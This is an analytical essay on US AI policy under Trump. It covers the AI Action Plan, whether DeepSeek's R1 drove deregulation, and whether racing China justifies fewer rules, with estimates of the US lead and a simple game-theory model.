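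Vivek Chilukuri, of the security think tank CNAS, saw another difficulty in the plan. He wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that calling for dominance is hard to reconcile with asking allies to build on American technology, because allies already fear depending on it. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes a similar criticism.

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, asked what the goal of the race is (Brookie, Herr and colleagues). He compared it to the contest between Britain and Germany to build ever larger battleships before the First World War, in which industry helped set the terms of the debate and construction no longer matched either country's security needs. Without an agreed goal, an accelerationist, a hawk and a chip exporter can all support "AI dominance" while wanting different things. The phrase is therefore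 useful for holding a coalition together, but shared support for it is poor evidence that the members think alike.

### Who had asked for what in the Action Plan

The plan's recommendations are more specific than its slogans, so they are easier to compare with what each camp had said before. The examples below are sorted by who had asked for something similar or clearly welcomed it. "Hawks" here includes the Biden-era security establishment.

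| Who wanted it | Recommendation | Reason for placing it there |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Revise or repeal federal rules and guidance that "unnecessarily hinder" AI | Andreessen wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could |
| Accelerationists | Limit AI funding for states whose AI rules may make the money less effective | Andreessen's firm had campaigned against California's safety bill |
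| Hawks | Extend export controls to components of chipmaking machines | The National Security Commission had proposed limits on chipmaking equipment in 2021 |
| Hawks | Test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and weapons | Biden's officials had founded an institute to test models |
| Both | Speed up permits for data centers and offer federal land for them | Developers need the capacity, and CNAS sees energy as a field of competition with China |
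| Both | Export complete packages of American chips, models and applications | Andreessen and Horowitz wanted government help abroad, and CNAS called the idea overdue |
| Both, though some hawks object | Encourage open models | Andreessen opposed all barriers to them, and a CNAS researcher wanted America to overtake China's |
| Neither | Remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk | The quarrel over "woke AI" |
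| Neither | Retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI | The administration's promises to workers |
| Neither | Help courts deal with deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images | Worry about false evidence |

Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan, which groups them under 30 headings. On a rough sort, 15 of the headings cover mainly things that hawks had wanted, 10 suit both camps and 4 suit neither. Only the heading on red tape clearly belongs to the accelerationists alone. Another reader could reasonably classify several headings differently, and the number of headings is a poor guide to importance, since most of what makes the plan deregulatory falls under the headings on red tape and data center permits. But the count does rule out the idea that the plan is simply an accelerationist program presented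 in patriotic terms.

The reasons given for each recommendation reveal more than the count. China appears by name in only three places in the plan: a proposal to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, a comparison of the two countries' electricity supply, and a passage on international organizations. Words such as "adversaries" and "rivals" obviously refer to China elsewhere, but not in the section on red tape, whose stated purpose is to maintain global leadership. To explain why Trump cancelled Biden's order, the officials quoted Vance's argument in Paris that heavy regulation would protect established companies and paralyze a promising technology. OpenAI's comments on the plan had offered them plenty of examples of the race argument, but they justified the most important deregulatory act with the argument that Andreessen and Horowitz had made in 2024.

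America's AI Action Plan also makes the case for standards that the National Security Commission made in 2021. It blames the slow adoption of AI partly on complicated regulation, distrust, and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". It has agencies fund research into how models work and how to control them, on the grounds that the armed forces can't rely on systems they don't understand. It also proposes a new binding rule for biology. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this instead of accepting voluntary promises.

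Some recommendations look like compromises. The government would test frontier models for dangers to national security "in partnership with" their developers, so hawks would get the tests and accelerationists would avoid a reporting duty. Other recommendations served neither camp's principles. *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’*, a commentary from the free-market Reason Foundation, objected that the plan gives agencies broad discretion over politically sensitive matters. Andreessen had complained in 2023 about "thought police" deciding what AI may say, so he shared the worry about ideological bias. But the plan's remedy was for federal officials to judge whether a company's model is objective before buying it, which seems inconsistent with opposition to speech codes.

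Reactions to the plan help show whether security institutions had adopted accelerationist policy. CNAS researchers welcomed the testing of frontier models, better enforcement of chip controls and research on reliable AI. They described the threat to states' funding without endorsing it. One of them, Janet Egan, thought the government might eventually need mandatory security requirements to protect AI models from theft. She also warned that one large accident could destroy public trust in AI, as nuclear accidents had done for nuclear power. The researchers liked much of the plan but kept the opinions the security establishment had held under Biden.

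There is better support for the claim that some people held both views. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) praises the plan for removing red tape, supporting open models and tightening chip controls. It also calls for monitoring of the top AI labs, which its author had long recommended, and argues that they should not have the option of withholding relevant information from the government. The essay combines accelerationist and security ideas, yet its position on reporting is closer to Biden's order than to Trump's repeal of it. A sincere merger of the two camps would therefore not necessarily have produced the policy that Trump adopted.

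Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the plan's introduction, Rubio as national security adviser. Sriram Krishnan and another policy adviser, Dean Ball, also played key roles, according to *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*. Trump's January order had instructed whoever held Rubio's post to help write the plan, so Rubio's signature is weak evidence that the security establishment had joined the accelerationists. Officials with different aims also often settle on a sentence that each can accept, and the published text doesn't show who wanted it, who tolerated it and who opposed it. Early drafts with each office's changes would be much better evidence.

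It is also easy to recommend something without acting on it. The plan tells the State Department to help counter Chinese influence in the bodies that set technical standards, and a hawk comparing texts would count that as a victory. But Brookie and colleagues point out that the department had closed the office responsible for that work earlier the same month.

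## Whether DeepSeek caused the change

On 27 January 2025, a week after Trump returned to office, American technology shares fell sharply because of R1, an AI model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Many people think alarm over DeepSeek drove the deregulatory turn. Defenders of the security explanation find this claim appealing because they need to identify something that changed in early 2025. Biden's officials had also feared China, but they still wrote rules. The dates look suggestive because DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and new calls for deregulation followed, as Transformer notes.

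### What R1 was and what it cost

R1 is a reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained to write out a long series of steps before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company compared it with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a high-school mathematics competition, and o1 solved 79.2%. They were also about equal in competitive programming. OpenAI's model did better on graduate-level science questions (75.7% against 71.5%) and much better at recalling obscure facts (47% against 30%). But DeepSeek let anyone download and modify R1, while OpenAI kept o1 closed.

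DeepSeek's training method was fairly simple. Its engineers started from V3, a general model they had published in December 2024. To make a first version called R1-Zero, they gave the model problems with checkable answers, collected 16 attempts at each, and had software mark every attempt. They then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

score = (reward for the attempt − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

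Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with high scores. This training used no human-written solutions and no second AI model as judge, and it raised R1-Zero's result in the mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1, the engineers added example solutions and further training, partly to make the reasoning readable.

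The price that startled people, about $6 million, was the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model, although Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, gave it as the cost of R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek gave no figure for R1's own training until September 2025, when it put the cost at $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The two figures total just under $5.9 million, whereas rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions.

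DeepSeek warned that the V3 figure left out earlier research and trial experiments. It also calculated the figure as if it had rented the chips, although it trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048. The R1 figure covers only time on H800 chips, so it leaves out the engineers' earlier tests on a smaller model, which used other chips. The $6 million was therefore the cost of the final training runs, and it was a mistake to compare it with an American lab's total spending.

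Investors had been betting that AI would need enormous numbers of chips, and R1 made them doubt it. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, erasing $589 billion of its market value. The Edge Singapore reported that this was the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock-market history, more than double the previous record of $279 billion. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Meyer that investors seemed to think a "fast follower" could get much of the benefit without paying to be at the frontier.

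Washington worried instead about how close China had come. Sacks estimated that the US was three to six months ahead and said Chinese companies were catching up very fast, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

### The order of events

| Date | Event | Could R1 have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's AI order | No |
| 8 July 2024 | The Republican platform repeats the promise | No |
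| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order, and DeepSeek releases R1 | Almost certainly not |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump makes "global AI dominance" federal policy | Possibly, but nothing suggests it |
| 27 January 2025 | Technology shares fall, and Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" | Yes |
| 23 July 2025 | The administration publishes the AI Action Plan | Yes |

These dates rule out DeepSeek as the cause of the repeal. Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel Biden's order on "Day One", as The Washington Times (2024) reported, and he did so thirteen months later. In its platform, the Republican Party (2024) complained that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The passage on AI does not mention China. The drafters did name China in the chapter on trade, where they promised "Strategic Independence from China", so they probably did not see the repeal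 mainly as China policy.

Some of Trump's supporters were making the race argument months before DeepSeek released R1. On the podcast he hosts with Ben Horowitz, Marc Andreessen objected in July 2024 to "onerous regulations" that would hold America back "while China lights up on this", according to Fortune (2024). Horowitz read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's AI executive order, approved of it, and mentioned that the two of them had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. If the race argument did influence the repeal, it came from people like them.

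V3 also came a year after Trump's promise in Iowa. DeepSeek published it, with its startlingly low cost, while Trump's team was preparing to take office, so it could have influenced the team's plans. But at most it gave Trump another reason to keep his promise, and there is no sign that he was thinking of breaking it.

The order of 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), is a harder case because R1 had been out for three days, and an official who followed Chinese AI closely might have known about it. But the order does not mention DeepSeek, and Trump took some of its wording from the platform, which was more than six months old. Eric Gastfriend, who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy, according to Fortune (2025). Trump also made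 AI dominance the official goal four days before the market panicked, so the panic cannot explain the goal.

### Whether R1 proved the repeal right

Sacks used the panic over R1 to defend Trump's earlier repeal of Biden's executive order. He wrote on X that R1 showed the AI race "will be very competitive" and that Trump was "right to rescind the ...", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. He added that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. He may have sincerely believed this, but he gave this reason after the repeal, and it is a weak one.

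Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for its own AI companies. Biden's order also had not prevented OpenAI from releasing o1, the American model that R1 matched. By Sacks's own account, o1 came out about four months before R1, when the order had been in force for almost a year.

Biden's reporting duty would not even have applied to a model like R1, which fell far below the threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A common way to estimate the computation is to multiply the number of learned values the model uses at each step by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six:

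6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3's estimated training compute was about a thirtieth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. The extra training for R1 added only about 5% to the chip time. The cluster was also far too small to trigger the order's separate reporting requirement for owners of large data centers. An American start-up could have built both models under the order without reporting anything.

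Sacks could reply that he, like the Action Plan, was referring to stricter rules that might have followed. That is a reasonable worry, but R1 provides no evidence about it either, because nobody had written those rules.

### Opposite lessons from one model

Trump wasn't especially alarmed. On the day of the market fall, he told House Republicans in Florida that American companies should be "laser-focused on competing to win". In the same speech he said that R1 might be "very much a positive development" because it pointed to cheaper AI, according to The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants*. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, attacked China over AI at the same gathering, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025). Andreessen agreed with Trump about the lower costs. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Meyer that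 national-security officials would be less pleased than people interested in the technology itself.

Trump also threatened that day to put tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. That could have roughly doubled the cost of the chips American developers needed most. Trager said the tariffs and the drive to build AI "are in clear tension". Trump wanted chip factories in the US, which hawks want too, so the threat doesn't show that he was indifferent to China. But the timing would be odd if fear of losing the AI race had been driving his policy.

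DeepSeek probably had more effect on Congress, though less on its hearings than their titles suggest. In July 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held an AI hearing called "Principles for Regulation". In May 2025, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee held one called "Winning the AI Race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Cruz's hearing alongside the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed the same month. The hearing titles probably differ partly because Senate control had passed from Democrats to Republicans, and partly because the Commerce Committee has more reason than the Judiciary Committee to take an interest in industrial competition.

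The arguments predated DeepSeek. Senator Coons worried about Chinese AI at the first of the subcommittee's 2023 hearings. At a hearing in July 2024, Vance, then a senator, warned that "preemptive overregulation" would entrench the large technology companies. DeepSeek gave people who already held such views a vivid example, and it may have made the race argument harder to resist, but it probably did not cause the hearings or the moratorium.

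Josh Hawley responded by proposing more restrictions. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned imports and exports of "AI technology" between the two countries. On its face, the import ban would have covered downloading R1. The bill would also have restricted joint research and prohibited investment in certain Chinese AI companies, according to the Internet Governance Project, which thought it threatened the open-source software that many AI systems depend on. Hawley had proposed licenses for advanced AI in 2023, so for him fear of China did not mean favoring light regulation at home. His bill came within weeks of R1, but Congress had been cutting technology ties with China since 2018, so DeepSeek probably sped up the bill rather than giving him the idea for it.

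DeepSeek is a more plausible cause of the administration's support for American open models. In November 2024 Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told The Washington Times that it was unclear how Trump's team viewed open-source AI. Eight months later, the administration encouraged it in the Action Plan. In between, people around the world had started building on DeepSeek's R1, a free Chinese model. By September 2025 R1 was the most popular open model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, with 10.9 million downloads. That would bother anyone who, like Sacks and Krishnan, measured victory by how much of the world uses American technology. But accelerationists and some people in Biden's government had already defended open models. R1 made their case more urgent and made the policy acceptable to some hawks.

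Other hawks could see R1 as a reason to guard American models more closely. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying those models' reasoning, but acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Outside researchers told Scientific American that DeepSeek's published method was probably good enough to explain the results.

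DeepSeek may well have caused the Action Plan's proposal to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, since few officials would have bothered with this before a Chinese model became popular with Americans. But that proposal is a small part of the plan. DeepSeek is less likely to have caused the plan's more general emphasis on a race, because Thierer had predicted two months before R1 that the new administration would focus more on using AI to gain an advantage over China.

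People disagreed most directly about chips. Critics of export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed and had only made Chinese engineers more efficient. The Internet Governance Project argued that the controls were making Chinese companies more competitive. But the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China asked Trump's national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to consider more controls on the chips that DeepSeek relied on. Some people also suspected that DeepSeek secretly had large numbers of Nvidia's best chips, which would mean the controls needed better enforcement.

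R1 was poor evidence for either side. DeepSeek trained it mainly on H800 chips, which the US did not ban from sale to China until 2023, so we can learn little from its success about how a company would do without them. DeepSeek had also admitted that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck, which suggests that the controls were having some effect. Bresnick estimated that they had so far cut China's capacity to train AI by only 10 to 15 percent, and expected the gap to widen as American companies installed newer chips. He thought it could take another year or two to see whether the controls worked. Both sides cited DeepSeek without waiting to find out, in support of policies they had favored before R1 was released.

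## Whether competing with China requires less regulation

The disputes over DeepSeek did not settle whether competing with China requires less regulation. The answer matters for explaining why the US deregulated AI. If competition does require fewer rules, fear of China could have led officials to deregulate without any influence from accelerationists or lobbyists. If it doesn't, something besides that fear led them to do so.

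The argument needs five premises:

1. The US and China are in a race to build the most advanced AI.
2. America's lead is small.
3. Rules would slow American developers enough to matter.
4. China would not slow down if America did.
5. Losing the race would be worse than the dangers of running it with few rules.

All five have to be true. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each and treats them as independent should be only about 33 percent sure that all five are true.

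In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the argument that the US must deregulate to compete with China the "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether deregulation delivers the security it promises, without debating whether "arms race" is a good metaphor. In his view, it does so only if moving faster can produce a lasting lead, if rules slow development enough to matter, and if reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty release removes. He thinks all three assumptions are false. People who make the race argument rarely mention the first assumption, but their argument depends on it, because a lead of a few months is worth little if China can soon catch up.

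### Whether the two countries are in the same race

Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China seems to be pursuing a different goal in AI than the United States. American companies want the most capable systems, including AI that can improve itself, whatever they cost. Chinese companies want their models to be widely used, so they give away models that cost less to develop and are good enough for many jobs.

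Chinese policy mostly fits this description. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* describes a government that cracked down on technology companies around the time of the COVID lockdowns, then changed course to revive the economy. The government now prioritizes adoption through an initiative called AI Plus, which promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care and farming. In August 2025 China's cabinet set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Two months later the Communist Party included AI Plus in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

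According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Beijing discouraged its own labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, although these were better than anything the labs could get at home. A country trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would presumably have bought them, but one preparing for a longer race might refuse them to build up its own chip industry. Beijing's decision is therefore better evidence of how soon China is trying to reach AGI than of whether it wants to get there first.

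Some people in China do talk about winning. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. So there is some kind of race, and probably two: one for capability, which American companies care about more, and one for users.

Safety rules for frontier models matter much less in the race for users. Lohn warns that cheap Chinese models undercut American AI services, and removing safety tests from the most expensive American models would do little to change that. This is a problem for Sacks and Krishnan, who defined victory as American technology having customers all over the world.

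### How far ahead the US is

In January 2025 Sacks estimated the American lead over China in AI at three to six months. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he was estimating six to nine months and warning that overregulation could lose the US its lead. By his own figures the lead had grown. Two rough estimates can't show whether deregulation caused that growth, though he could credit it.

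Researchers usually measure the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, which is a rough guide to how far behind China is because Chinese companies make the leading open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a general index. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own general index. Its researcher Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of cybersecurity skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking evaluations for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, combines 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

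| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, June 2026 | The two countries overall | 6–9 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The best open models since January, on general ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
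| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| LessWrong post | Open models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| LessWrong post | Open models on secret tests | 8–10 months |

Results on public and secret tests probably differ because developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so estimates from public tests may understate the gap. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that open models trailed by 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025 and have since come closer, while the LessWrong post found that the overall gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1.

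America's advantage in computing capacity is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the capacity delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An advantage in capacity can't be converted precisely into a lead in months, but capacity limits how many experiments a country's developers can run and how many people can use the results, and the US has a large margin on that measure.

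Abiri argues that no lead in AI can last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet American AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment that year, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese ones.

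He thinks the spending produced such a small lead because knowledge spreads and costs fall quickly. Developers publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers. The price of getting answers of a given quality from a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, so followers can soon afford capabilities that were expensive for the leader.

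The MMLU figures exaggerate the convergence, because two models that both answer nearly every question correctly can't have very different scores. In Raschka's figures, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3, a predecessor of the current leader, was 95 days behind. These lags suggest that Chinese developers match each American model within months, and that the US has kept its lead by releasing a better one by then.

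People who believe the race will be decisive can discount both kinds of figure. They hold what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, which includes Aschenbrenner's forecast that automated AI research will turn a small lead into a decisive one. If that forecast is right, the record of 2024 to 2026 is weak evidence about the race after research is automated. The claim that a lasting lead is needed therefore rests on a prediction about automated research, which evidence about past models can't refute.

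### What a rule costs in time

Abiri gives examples of regulation that barely slowed companies or even sped them up. IBM cleared outside data for use in AI in 58% less time after adopting common standards for recording where data comes from. Britain's financial regulator let companies test products under supervision in a "sandbox" scheme and approved them 40% faster than usual. Companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Abiri also cites an economic model in which minimal regulation is never best for consumers and strict regulation becomes best when foreign competition is intense.

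Abiri's examples vary in quality. IBM's change shows the value of standards, which a company can adopt without a law. Companies that complete a regulator's tests were probably stronger than their peers to begin with. The economic model measures consumer welfare, not national security. Abiri also treats a survey of investors who wanted regulatory clarity as early evidence about AI rules, but the survey was about digital assets.

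Abiri's best example of a faster regulator is the US Food and Drug Administration, which cut its median review of a new drug from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Even a review that short would use up the entire American lead as Sacks estimates it. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do real harm, so on his evidence, whether competing with China requires less regulation depends on which rule a government is considering.

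Take a rule under which the government examines each frontier model before its release. If every day of review is a day of lost lead, and a month has 30 days, the cost is:

share of the lead lost = length of the review ÷ length of the lead

| | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 17% | 11% |
| 90-day review | 50% | 33% |

The voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026 last up to 30 days. The calculation that gives a loss of 11 to 17 percent, or of half, treats a delayed release as a delayed training run. The smaller loss would be noticeable and the larger would alarm anyone who takes the race seriously, but while officials examine a finished model, its developer can train the next one and use the finished one in its own research. If a company finishes a model every four months and each waits 30 days, customers get every model 30 days late, but the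 tenth is no further behind schedule than the first. The wait is shorter if officials work alongside the company's own testers.

A late release does deprive the company of revenue and user feedback, and businesses and the armed forces have to wait for a better tool. Raschka measures the lead by release dates, so by his measure a 30-day delay would also shorten it by 30 days, even if work inside the company had not slowed.

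A rule that stopped developers from using each new model to build the next one would cause a much longer delay. If each generation waited 90 days and nobody could do useful work in the meantime, three generations would take 270 days longer, enough to erase a nine-month lead. Both rules involve a 90-day wait, so an official can't tell from the length of the wait alone whether the race argument applies.

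### Whether China would slow down

Chinese developers already work under binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it, according to a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh that Abiri cites. More than 700 models had completed registration by the end of 2025, which Lawfare takes as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry.

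Abiri uses the ERNIE Bot delay to show that China is not a "wild west". But the delay is also a fairly good example of a rule slowing a company down, and he says elsewhere that good rules need not do this. He would reply that the approval process sped up. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect.

China's rules exist largely to control what chatbots say, so they don't show that China would accept limits on how powerful its models become. Regulators also weakened the rules to protect the industry, dropping a draft plan to license all such services in advance. Just Security finds that the American and Chinese governments have moved toward similar positions on safety. Biden gave safety and economic opportunity roughly equal priority and Trump made safety less of a priority, while Chinese planners have slowly begun to discuss the risks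 of frontier models. Both governments now seem to believe they can deal with the risks after gaining an advantage, and neither wants strict measures that its competitor might ignore.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the idea that China would race on while America slowed "complete BS". Some statements by Chinese officials support him. Xi called for strong regulation at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, and in September China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked for a global framework based on consensus. But China gives up little by making such statements, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down. How China would respond to an American slowdown is untested, because one has never happened.

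Slower American progress would also be likely to slow China, whatever its government wants, because Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer's model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities without the developer having to repeat the research.

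In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. An unnamed US official later said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, according to Reuters, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, says China relies on distillation because it is short of computing power, and estimates that it has about a tenth as much as the US. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which reports his view, summarizes an analysis that compares the US to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who slows down when the boat does.

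A review that delays American releases shortens the US lead by less if Chinese progress depends on those releases. If Chinese developers always need six months after an American release to match it, a 30-day review delays both countries by 30 days and leaves the lead unchanged. If only half of Chinese progress depended on American releases, the same review would shorten the lead by about 15 days.

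The speedboat comparison works less well for a long pause. If American companies released nothing better for a year, Chinese developers could finish catching up with the models they already had access to, but they would need their own research to go further. A long pause might therefore eliminate America's lead without giving China much of a lead.

The agencies' accusation that Chinese companies were copying American models on a huge scale is hard to reconcile with the premise that China will keep its speed whatever America does. Trump rejected a slowdown that same month, arguing that it would help China. A China hawk who believed the agencies would have reason to require American companies to protect their models better, which would be a new regulation.

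### When racing is the best choice

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much depends on the premise that losing would be worse than the risks. Each country either races, with few rules, or restrains its developers. A country that races alone gains 3 points from being ahead, and the other loses 5. Each country that races also makes a catastrophe more likely, which takes 2 points from both countries. Each cell lists the American result first and the Chinese result second.

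| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −7, +1 |
| **US races** | +1, −7 | −4, −4 |

The US does better by racing whether China restrains its developers (+1 rather than 0) or races (−4 rather than −7). China faces the same choice, so both race and end up at −4, although both would get 0 if they both restrained their developers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to what Abiri means by "mutually assured deregulation".

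Racing comes out best only because the added risk is small, at 2 points per racer. Racing is better against a restrained rival because being ahead is worth 3 points, and better against a racing rival because it avoids a 5-point loss from being left behind. If each racer added 4 points of risk, a country should race only if the other did, so a Chinese promise that inspectors could check would change America's best choice. At 6 points, neither should race even if the other did, because being left behind would be better than adding to the danger.

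People who disagree about the race often disagree about these numbers. Amadori and colleagues find that believers in dominance and people who fear extinction expect AI to advance about as fast and become about as powerful, but disagree over whether anyone will be able to control it. Believers in dominance think a country that falls behind would lose almost everything, and they consider the added risk modest. People who fear extinction think the risk outweighs everything else and that it hardly matters whose AI escapes control. A third group expects AI to transform work without producing decisive weapons, so it would make all the numbers smaller and sees the contest as mainly economic.

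The game also equates every rule with a decision to fall behind, although a country could adopt a rule that shortens a nine-month lead by a few days and still be racing.

Abiri asks whether fewer rules make a country safer in the near, medium and long term, a division he takes from Dario Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony. The near-term dangers are fake media and cyberattacks. The usual remedies for fake media are labels that record where a file came from, disclosure of how platforms promote content, and liability for companies that ignore foreseeable harm. Abiri argues that companies will do little of this unless the law requires it. For the medium term, Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, and Abiri wants developers to submit powerful models to audits before release. For the long term, Abiri fears that a race toward AGI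 would lead developers to neglect the problem of controlling it.

The warning about biology has proved fairly accurate. In September 2026, a little over three years after the testimony, Anthropic described five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This is good evidence that some rules would improve security. Whether that benefit would outweigh the drawbacks depends on the value of a lead of some months, which in turn depends on the disputed question of automated research.

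American rules also can't bind someone who downloads a Chinese model. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 worked backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* estimates that China's chip shortage and American efforts against distillation will delay Chinese rivals to Anthropic's Mythos by months, or a year at most. Reviewing American models therefore gives defenders only a limited time before anyone can get similar abilities, though that time could still be valuable if they use it to repair their systems.

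### The best case for the race argument

A careful defender of the China-race argument would concede that not every rule helps China. They could still argue that automated research may soon make a lead of months decisive and that, because nobody knows when, officials should be reluctant to give up any of that lead. On this view, a single 30-day review is tolerable, but agencies add requirements more readily than they remove them, so harmless rules could develop into dangerous ones that delay the use of new models in research.

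Conflicting state rules strengthen the case for less regulation. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, noted in *AI raises the stakes for national security* that by early 2026 New York and California had both passed AI safety laws, and that California's had taken effect on 1 January. A developer can test its model once if one state accepts the tests that another requires, but if each state requires its own, the developer pays for both without making the model any safer. If two laws contradict each other, no single version of the model can satisfy both. A lobbyist quoted by Lawfare said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down."

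Much of this cost is the same for large and small companies, so it burdens small ones most. Abiri himself reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised costs in the sector by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks disproportionately. Some of them stopped offering mortgages. An American start-up that spends its money on lawyers has less left to compete with DeepSeek.

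The natural remedy for conflicting rules is a single federal rule, and Google asked the White House for "a unified national framework" in 2025. Defenders of the race argument can answer that Congress has not passed one, so the choice is between many sets of rules and none. That is a fair reply about state laws, but it isn't relevant to Biden's executive order, which was federal and applied nationwide.

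Even this version of the argument justifies only part of what the administration did. It supports opposing long compulsory waits and contradictory state laws, and issuing data center permits faster. It gives almost no reason to cancel the duty to report safety tests, because reporting did not require anyone to wait for approval. An official who accepted all five premises would still have needed another reason for the repeal. The most likely reason is that reporting would have led to licensing, but that is a prediction about American politics that someone could believe regardless of their views on China.

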